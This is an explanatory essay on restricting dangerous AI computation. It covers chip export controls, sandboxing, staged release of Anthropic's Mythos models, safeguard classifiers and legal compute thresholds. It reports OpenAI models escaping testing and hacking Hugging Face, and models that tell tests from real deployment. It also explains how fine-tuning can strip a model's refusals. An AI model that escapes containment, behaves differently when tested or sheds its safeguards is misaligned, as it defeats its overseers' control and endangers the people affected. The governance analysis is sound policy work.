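# Restricting access to dangerous AI computation: compute controls, sandboxing, staged release and capability throttling

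## What can be restricted, and at which point

Restricting access to AI computation means limiting who can run which computations and on what data, and how much of a model's ability they can use. The restriction may be an export licence requirement for chips, an isolated test machine, a list of approved customers, or a filter that stops a chatbot from answering one question.

The idea comes partly from computer security, where engineers have long limited users and programs to the rights their tasks require, and have run untrusted software on isolated machines. It also comes from a philosophical argument about machines far more intelligent than people. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided ways to keep such a machine from doing harm into capability control, which restricts what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.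 His capability controls included boxing (limiting the machine's contact with the world) and stunting (limiting its abilities or its information). *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes written for a reading group on the book, raises the concern that such controls only delay the danger, because a less careful developer can build an unrestricted machine in the meantime. The notes also acknowledge that a restricted machine might be useful enough to help people reach a safer position. Developers of current models have to plan for both hostile users, who were mostly what concerned security engineers, and the hostile machines that concerned Bostrom.

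### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI system. It can be measured in chip-hours or in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For example, if a chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a computation of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours. Running continuously, 20,000 such chips would finish it in 58 days. Real chips would take longer because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

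The three technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and finished models, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Many proposals for control therefore start with chips.

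Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. During a training run, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The next stage, post-training, uses less compute and turns the raw model into, for instance, an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

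Inference means running a trained model to get an output. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but models produce so many answers that inference takes up most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. Developers have also raised performance by letting models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, which uses more inference compute, so a limit on training compute does not cap what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed three of the main instruments that use compute thresholds, from the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that all three attach duties to training but not to inference.

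### Who holds the weights

A person who uses a chatbot normally has no direct access to the model's weights. The text goes to the company's servers, which run inference and send back an answer. Other companies' software can also send requests through an API (application programming interface) without receiving the weights. Because the company keeps the weights, it can ask who the customer is, keep records, screen requests, replace the model with a corrected version overnight, or close an account.

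None of that works once someone has downloaded a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, name three powers that a developer gives up by publishing weights: gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. Their account has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models itself. Anyone with the weights and enough skill can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and then share the altered copy with many others. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but copies survive on private machines. The developer therefore can't reverse the decision to publish, whereas it can still open a closed model later.

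Even with open weights, running or fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An actor who rents chips also still depends on a cloud provider. Keeping weights closed restricts access only until someone steals or leaks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

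There are also steps between closed and open. A developer can offer a model only inside its own app, through an API, or through an API that lets customers fine-tune the model without receiving the weights. Each step gives users more freedom and the developer less control.

### From the chip to a single request

A model passes through a series of points at which someone could restrict it.

| Point | Possible restriction | Who could impose it |
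|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse or license sales; build limits into the hardware | Chip maker, government |
| Cloud cluster | Check customers' identity, limit their chips, suspend accounts | Cloud provider, government |
| Training data | Leave out dangerous material | Developer |
| Training run | Require notice, a licence or extra checks above a compute threshold | Government, developer |
| Internal testing | Delay or stop a model that shows a dangerous ability | Developer, often with outside testers |
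| Internal use | Review the model before staff use it; keep it in a sandbox | Developer |
| Limited release | Admit only vetted users, for stated purposes | Developer, government |
| Public release | Keep the weights private; withhold the model or some abilities | Developer, government |
| Single request | Block it, pass it to a weaker model, limit volume or computing time | Developer, or whoever runs the model |

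Claude Mythos Preview, a model the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, and its June successor publicly passed through most of these points.

Controls on chips apply before any particular model exists. Since October 2022 the US government has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations, which limits what Chinese developers can train but still lets American developers buy the chips. Limits built into the chips themselves are mostly still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one design in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic licence.

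Few developers own all the chips they use. Most, including Anthropic, have partnerships with large cloud companies, which therefore control access to some of the hardware. A cloud provider can suspend an account, ration chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model. Providers already take such steps routinely, but a customer can move to a provider in a country with laxer rules, and cloud providers can't restrict a company that uses its own data centre.

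Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on publicly available internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, mentions several methods of cleaning and filtering the data, including automatic classification. A developer could use such classification to remove detailed virology, for example, but Anthropic describes its filtering only in general terms.

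Early signs during the training run suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems, a concern close to Bostrom's. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. One day is a short time to examine such a model, and the company later reported problems in its safety processes that came to light after staff had begun using it.

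Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its skill at attacking software. It gave access to a few partners that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

Two months later Anthropic launched one model in two versions, with safeguards that depend on who the user is. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic said is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

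The last point at which access can be restricted is the single request. Separate classifier models screen what users send to Fable 5 for requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on this one's outputs) or building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system then either refuses the request or passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user about the switch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. The government can still restrict access after a launch. US export controls were applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks, and Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security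 Guardrails* that both models returned on 1 July.

### Two dangerous computations

A dangerous computation is a training run or use of a model that could cause severe harm. Training and use require different controls.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write software, and the finished model turns out to be able to break into computer networks. Mythos Preview came close to this. In Anthropic's tests, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The training run only produces a file of weights, and the harm comes later, from whoever uses that file. But the run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and if the developer rents them, the cloud provider knows the customer and can see the scale of the job. A government can demand advance notice, a provider can decline the job, and the developer can pause for tests. Once the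 run is over, the weights need to be protected.

When someone asks a public chatbot for help producing a pathogen, the computation takes seconds or minutes, on chips that are serving thousands of other people. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) describes what a data centre operator can ordinarily see: how many chips a customer uses, of which type and when, and how much internet traffic flows in and out. From this the operator can often tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves users needs constant traffic, but cannot tell what any user asked. Only a party that can read the request can stop it. In practice that is the company running the model, which can use a safeguard classifier or a rule that unvetted users get no detailed help on the subject. If the model runs on the requester's own computer, nobody else can read the request or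 stop it.

Ansari observes that identity checks also differ, since checks on training involve a few large customers who commit to long jobs, while checks on inference would have to handle a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by other software. A compute threshold would not stop the question about the pathogen, and a classifier on a company's servers would not hinder someone who had stolen the network-attacking model.

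The examples also involve different people. The firm that serves a model to customers may not be the developer that trained it, and users are a third group. Ansari adds a fourth, people who modify models, and treats each group as a possible adversary, since a firm serving a model could, for example, lie about which model it is running. A rule that binds only developers would not cover that lie.

### Dual-use abilities and how developers find them

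Removing a dangerous ability from a model would often remove something valuable too. Finding flaws in software, for example, takes largely the same skill whether the goal is to fix them or to break in. Abilities that serve both protective and harmful ends are called dual-use. Biology has them as well, since a model that helps a laboratory with vaccine research may also provide information that would help someone make a weapon. Because nobody can cleanly separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, many access controls try to distinguish between users or purposes instead.

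Developers usually learn that a model has such an ability by testing for it. In a dangerous-capability test, they give the model tasks that would matter in a real attack, such as exploiting a flaw in a web browser, and record how often it succeeds. For biological risks, they also ask experts to probe the model and run uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some tests use a version of the model without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful only", because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

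A developer then needs a rule for turning a result into a decision. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these often tie a level of ability to a required precaution. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress in AI research into one. The company judged that Mythos Preview fell below this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Based on the test results, its managers still decided to keep the model from the public, although Anthropic states that the framework did not require this.

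The evidence is often weaker than it was for Mythos Preview's hacking skills. In 2025 several developers added safeguards against biological misuse because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a weapon, which requires much less evidence than showing that it would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests could also miss a dangerous ability, because results before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment.

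A company that serves its model from its own machines can correct a mistake of this kind by adding a classifier or withdrawing the model, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer planning to publish weights should set its limits lower from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it should test what the model can do after being deliberately fine-tuned for harm, since someone may eventually do this.

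## The case for controlling access, and the case against

Much of the case for controlling AI through its hardware comes from a paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its nineteen authors, who work at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, disagree about which of its proposals would be desirable, but they agree that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

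### Four properties of chips

Large computing clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power. Amazon's cloud business has announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A system of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Newer sites are far larger. The industry newsletter *Data Centers 2026* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the first to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI (2025) mapped the largest American sites from satellite images, permits and other public sources, without any legal power to inspect them. But it has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts, and the 20,000-chip machine would fall well below that. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing or how many customers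 share them.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Two users also can't use the same processing time at once. Neither is true of algorithms and published data, which people can copy freely. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The regulator can use these figures to work out whether a cluster could complete a training run of a given size. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

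The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and these took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use for AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

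Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and finished models low on detectability and medium on excludability. These ratings are a large part of why they favor regulating development as well as use. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a state has trained a dangerous model, it may have no way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

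### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. One is visibility, which means knowing who can build advanced AI and, ideally, who is doing so. Governments could require cloud companies to report very large training jobs, or they could keep an international register of AI chips. Either would give them some warning before a model exists.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls deny it to some buyers, while public computing centres subsidise it for academics. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, write that a government could also buy a large reserve of compute and use it to influence the overall pace of AI progress.

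Enforcement means responding to violations or making them impossible. A regulator could cut off an offender's supply of chips. Chip makers could also build chips that exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that a buyer couldn't link thousands of them into a training cluster. A third option is to require several parties to sign a very large training run cryptographically before it can start. Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard that requires more than one authorised person to unlock them.

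The paper calls these hardware designs highly speculative, because nobody has shown that they would withstand tampering. A switch that lets a regulator turn off chips remotely could also let a hacker do so. The paper recommends reviewing any compute control at least once a year, and reserving such controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. According to the paper, ordinary penalties after the event should be enough for most other harms from AI. This significantly limits the case for compute controls, since most complaints about AI concern these ordinary harms.

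### The argument from unverified safety

The four properties make control of compute possible, but they don't show that it would be a good idea. For that, supporters need an argument about safety, which applies equally to sandboxes, throttled models and staged release. It has five premises:

1. Future AI models could cause catastrophic harm, either because people misuse them or because the models act against their developers' intentions.
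2. Nobody can yet verify that a highly capable model is safe.
3. Developers and governments can restrict access to a model, or to the chips for training it, without such verification.
4. Restriction limits the harm that an unsafe model can do and delays the arrival of more dangerous ones.
5. People will use the delay to make advanced models safe, or to protect society against them.

The conclusion is that developers and governments should restrict the most dangerous computations until someone can verify that they are safe.

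The second premise is well supported for now because pre-release tests are limited. The third is true in a limited sense, since an engineer can disconnect a machine from the internet without understanding the model on it. But choosing which models to restrict requires some estimate of their danger, and lifting a restriction requires a better estimate, so only a permanent ban would avoid the need for verification altogether.

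The fifth premise is the easiest for supporters to leave out. Carlsmith (2026) examines it at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and his main concern is that people could lose control of AI far more capable than they are. He thinks safe development depends on three things: safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast the danger; and capability restraint, the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Restraint doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it gives people more time for the other two.

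Carlsmith would spend most of that time on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. He expects AI systems to do much of this work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A pause that denied researchers capable models and the compute to run them would therefore hold back the research it was meant to make time for. He also wants a procedure for approving the next step once it is safe enough, with fresh checks at each new level of capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour an international ban, would instead use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a ban would hold.

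Alignment research does little to prevent misuse, because an obedient model will also obey a criminal. To reduce that danger, people must use the time gained by restricting access to build defences, such as repaired software or better protection against pathogens. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain important software fits this argument.

Delay also has a downside, because a safe superintelligence might save many of the about 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, who die each year. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, at roughly 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or individual lives. He thinks safety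 research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Without that research, even a perfectly enforced pause would not be worthwhile.

The amount of time a restriction can gain is very uncertain. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. But Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year, which puts Carlsmith's figure near the bottom of the range. At the sixtyfold rate, the developer with a tenth of the compute would catch up in about seven months. A pause might slow these efficiency gains by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, while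 AI systems that do research could speed them up.

### Small models can be dangerous

Critics object that the link between compute and danger is loose. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls it "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes low-compute models that people have exploited, or could exploit, to cause harm. All of them fall below the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act and run on hardware that export controls don't cover. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, using about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. A comparably small model could one day help someone design a pathogen. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that compute matters but calls thresholds an unstable substitute for defining and testing what makes a model usable as a weapon.

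Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They defend compute as a rough indicator for large general-purpose models, and say that small specialised models need other policies. They add that matching GPT-4 takes less compute each year, but the leading developers use more compute to go beyond it. If dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, a few companies will have them before everyone else does, and society will have some time to prepare.

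Limits on compute can also reduce the size of an attack. *Small models, big threats* acknowledges this for attacks that need more computation to reach more victims. A fraud campaign that writes to each target individually might be such an attack, but a pathogen spreads without further computation.

The objection defeats any scheme that relies on training compute alone to decide what is dangerous. It doesn't apply to sandboxes or safeguard classifiers, which don't depend on how much compute went into the model. It also doesn't defeat compute controls aimed only at the largest general models, as long as something else covers the small ones.

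### Control concentrates power

If a government can withhold compute for safety, it or a company can also withhold it for other reasons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of collective ways to run AI, argues that when a resource is easy to meter and deny, a few owners will control it by default. Academic researchers, smaller firms and most of the world already have orders of magnitude less compute than the leading developers.

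Rules could widen this gap. Sastry and colleagues worry that large companies would influence regulators to serve their own interests, and that governments would use control over compute to suppress dissent. They cite critics including Jeremy Howard, whose essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to proposals for regulating frontier models by calling for openness and broad consultation.

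Carlsmith replies that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. An AI regulator could likewise approve or stop a training run without owning the model. Unrestricted development might also concentrate power in whichever company or state got furthest ahead.

This reply works better within a country than between countries. No neutral body has authority over both the United States and China, and inspectors judging whether an American model was safe might have to learn secrets that American officials want to keep from Beijing. Plans for international restraint therefore tend towards a single joint project, or towards one dominant country imposing the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith counts this among his main worries about restraint.

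The objection is strongest when the same body both builds the models and decides who may use them. It counts against a world monopoly on AI, and much less against a national regulator whose decisions courts can review. It also applies to companies that restrict access voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it chose which organisations could use its Mythos Preview model. Independent testing would help, although *The LLM Mirage* warns that central testing can become a bottleneck that favours whoever has privileged access to the testers, and recommends keeping evaluators institutionally separate from commercial developers.

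### Privacy and legitimate research

People now do much of their work, shopping, reading and medical care through computers, so anyone who monitors computation could learn a great deal about them. Each new report that a company sends to a regulator could also leak, exposing trade secrets. Controls may hurt research too, because in most of computing people can try out an idea without asking permission. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom is a large part of why the digital economy has grown.

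Their answer is to monitor only the largest users. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Renting enough of them for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far more than any university laboratory could afford. A cloud company could identify these customers from its ordinary usage records. Future hardware might send the regulator a single bit showing only whether the customer had complied.

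This answer will weaken as training gets cheaper, because regulators will have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to track the same ability. Barnett concludes that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Regulators would be scrutinizing university laboratories well before that point.

Governments would have to restrict research itself to slow the trend. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months, and mentions tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be much scarier than monitoring chips. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to reject worldwide policing of ideas and small computers, but a weak reason to reject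 reporting rules for the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips.

A company that filters its model's answers can't exempt small users, because that would let through the people the filter is meant to stop. It has to screen everyone's requests, and will sometimes block a virologist with a legitimate question. Researchers can get wider access if they are vetted, but they must identify themselves and explain their work.

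### If only the careful hold back

The remaining objection, which also applies to Bostrom's capability controls, is that careless developers may overtake careful ones that slow down. Carlsmith takes this seriously, especially the possibility that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work, but only until the others catch up. If a developer stops competing altogether, the remaining ones can still create the same danger.

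He disputes the common assumption that rivals must always race. In his example, each side does best by matching the other. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Your government values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 20, and the shared world after mutual restraint at 60. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50 (half of 100) and restraint is worth 54 (90% of 60). If the rival races, holding back is worth only 8 (40% of 20), so your government should race too.

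Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. But the result is fragile. If a government values a rival-led world at 10 instead of 20, and the shared world at 55, restraint is worth 49.5 and racing is worth 50. A government that doesn't believe in the risk of extinction will race in either case. Governments that do believe in it need a way to check on each other, and Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Inspectors could detect large clusters of chips much more easily than secret research.

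A larger lead in AI may not make a country safer, either. Patell and Guest argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that rivals who saw American AI as a severe threat might take extreme preventive action against the United States. They recommend that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. Their recommendation concerns how a country uses AI more than how fast it develops it, so it supports only part of the case for slowing down.

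Some controls largely avoid the objection. Export controls on chips slow the rival, although Sastry and colleagues warn that they also give it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Withholding a finished model from the public reduces the developer's sales but doesn't have to stop its research. Anthropic's staff, for example, kept using Mythos Preview while it was withheld. The objection applies much more strongly to long pauses by a single company or country.

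Competition is also the only one of the four objections that could defeat the whole approach. If a careless developer has enough chips and no agreement binds it, it can eventually release a model as dangerous as the one that others withheld. Restricting the first model would then protect people only as far as someone had used the delay to fix the software, prepare the medical defences or learn how to make the next model safe.

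## Compute thresholds: which training runs count as dangerous

A government that wants to examine the riskiest models has to identify them, preferably before training is finished. The EU, California and New York do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. A run above the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, but it is large enough that lawmakers want someone to check.

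### Measuring a training run

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute of most language models. One is N, the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters. The other is D, the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. The total number of operations, C, is then roughly

C = 6ND

The six is the number of arithmetic operations that training performs per weight per token. When the network processes a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Inference requires only this forward pass. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each weight, so that the weight can be adjusted, and on each incoming number, so that the calculation can continue in the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication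 and one addition per weight, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six.

The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing tokens with one another, but this is a small share of the total for large models that train on texts of ordinary length. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these N should count only the weights used. A model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them per token needs about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If it used all its weights for every token, it would need 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

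Two models from the US company Meta show how the legal thresholds apply. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute C is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of the 10^26 that California and New York use.

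A developer or cloud provider can also estimate a training run's compute from chip-hours, as long as it allows for the time chips spend waiting. For example, 16,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, need about 69 days to train the larger model. Regulators rely on the figures developers report, since no jurisdiction that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined has an independent technical way to check them.

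### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a "model with systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way because of its abilities or impact, and it can amend the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to the threshold. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that month, postponed many of the Act's other rules, but the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) don't include the compute threshold.

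Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model. They must also evaluate it, try to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases asked to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

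So far the office has enforced the AI Act gently. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the AI Act Service Desk, describes talks with developers as the preferred first step. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The office may lack the staff to do much more. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that only 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models.

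California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets two levels of duty. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident puts lives at imminent risk, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The law firm Steptoe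 puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains the same 10^26 threshold and revenue line as California's law. The duties are also similar, but the text published by the State Senate shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before building or running a model covered by the law in the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says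 will start in 2027.

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from an October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days at full speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it set a lower threshold of 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws have no lower threshold for biology.

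None of the laws in force requires developers to get permission before training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlined a path in which companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval, as they do for a rocket launch. The EU has reached the notification stage, while the American states mostly require companies to publish and report.

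Even the reporting duties have gaps. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the law's 2025 text, losing control of a model is in itself a critical safety incident only if someone dies or gets hurt. An escape that damages only computers counts if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

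### How a dangerous model can stay below the threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, compute needs would halve 4.5 times in three years, so training a model with the same ability would then take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP (10^26 / 2^4.5), which is below every threshold in force, including the EU's.

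The result depends heavily on the rate. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an older figure of 16 months when it warns that California's fixed threshold will drift away from the abilities it was meant to capture. The last two rows below use the two ends of the range that Barnett cites.

| Assumed fall in compute needed | Cost after three years of an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it costs less than 10^25 FLOP |
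|---|---|---|
| Half every 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| Half every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| Threefold per year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixtyfold per year | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the sixtyfold rate, one modern chip could train the model in about two weeks, but nobody has shown that such a pace could last for three years. These estimates also concern general performance, and the compute needed for a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for the ability falls below the American thresholds almost immediately, because it started exactly at them.

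Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, can add a lot of ability for little compute. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model writes a trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Writing them takes two operations per weight per token and learning from them takes six, for a total of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This adds only 9% to the original training run, although it could make the model much better at programming or mathematics. California and New York include reinforcement learning in the total, and the EU counts all the compute used for training, but a small increase in the count may come with a large increase in danger. An outsider who applies the 6ND formula to the pre-training data alone will leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

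Compute spent on inference doesn't count toward a training threshold. The same model uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If its operator lets it write 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, it uses a hundred times as much, but its training total stays the same despite any gain in performance. Only limits on inference could address this.

Distillation creates a similar problem, because a student model can acquire much of a larger model's ability in a far smaller training run. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, summarised by JD Supra, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The legislature replaced that text, and the definition that takes effect in January has no such clause, so it excludes distilled models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

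Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Training the 405-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original run, and can be enough to remove its refusals. If the original developer does this, the extra compute counts toward the model's total. But California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it doesn't meet that definition and has no duties under the law. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a person who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards would use close to that much.

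Specialised models can fall outside the rules for a different reason. The American laws cover only foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, so a model that only designs proteins is not covered, however much compute its developer uses.

### Does a leaky filter still help?

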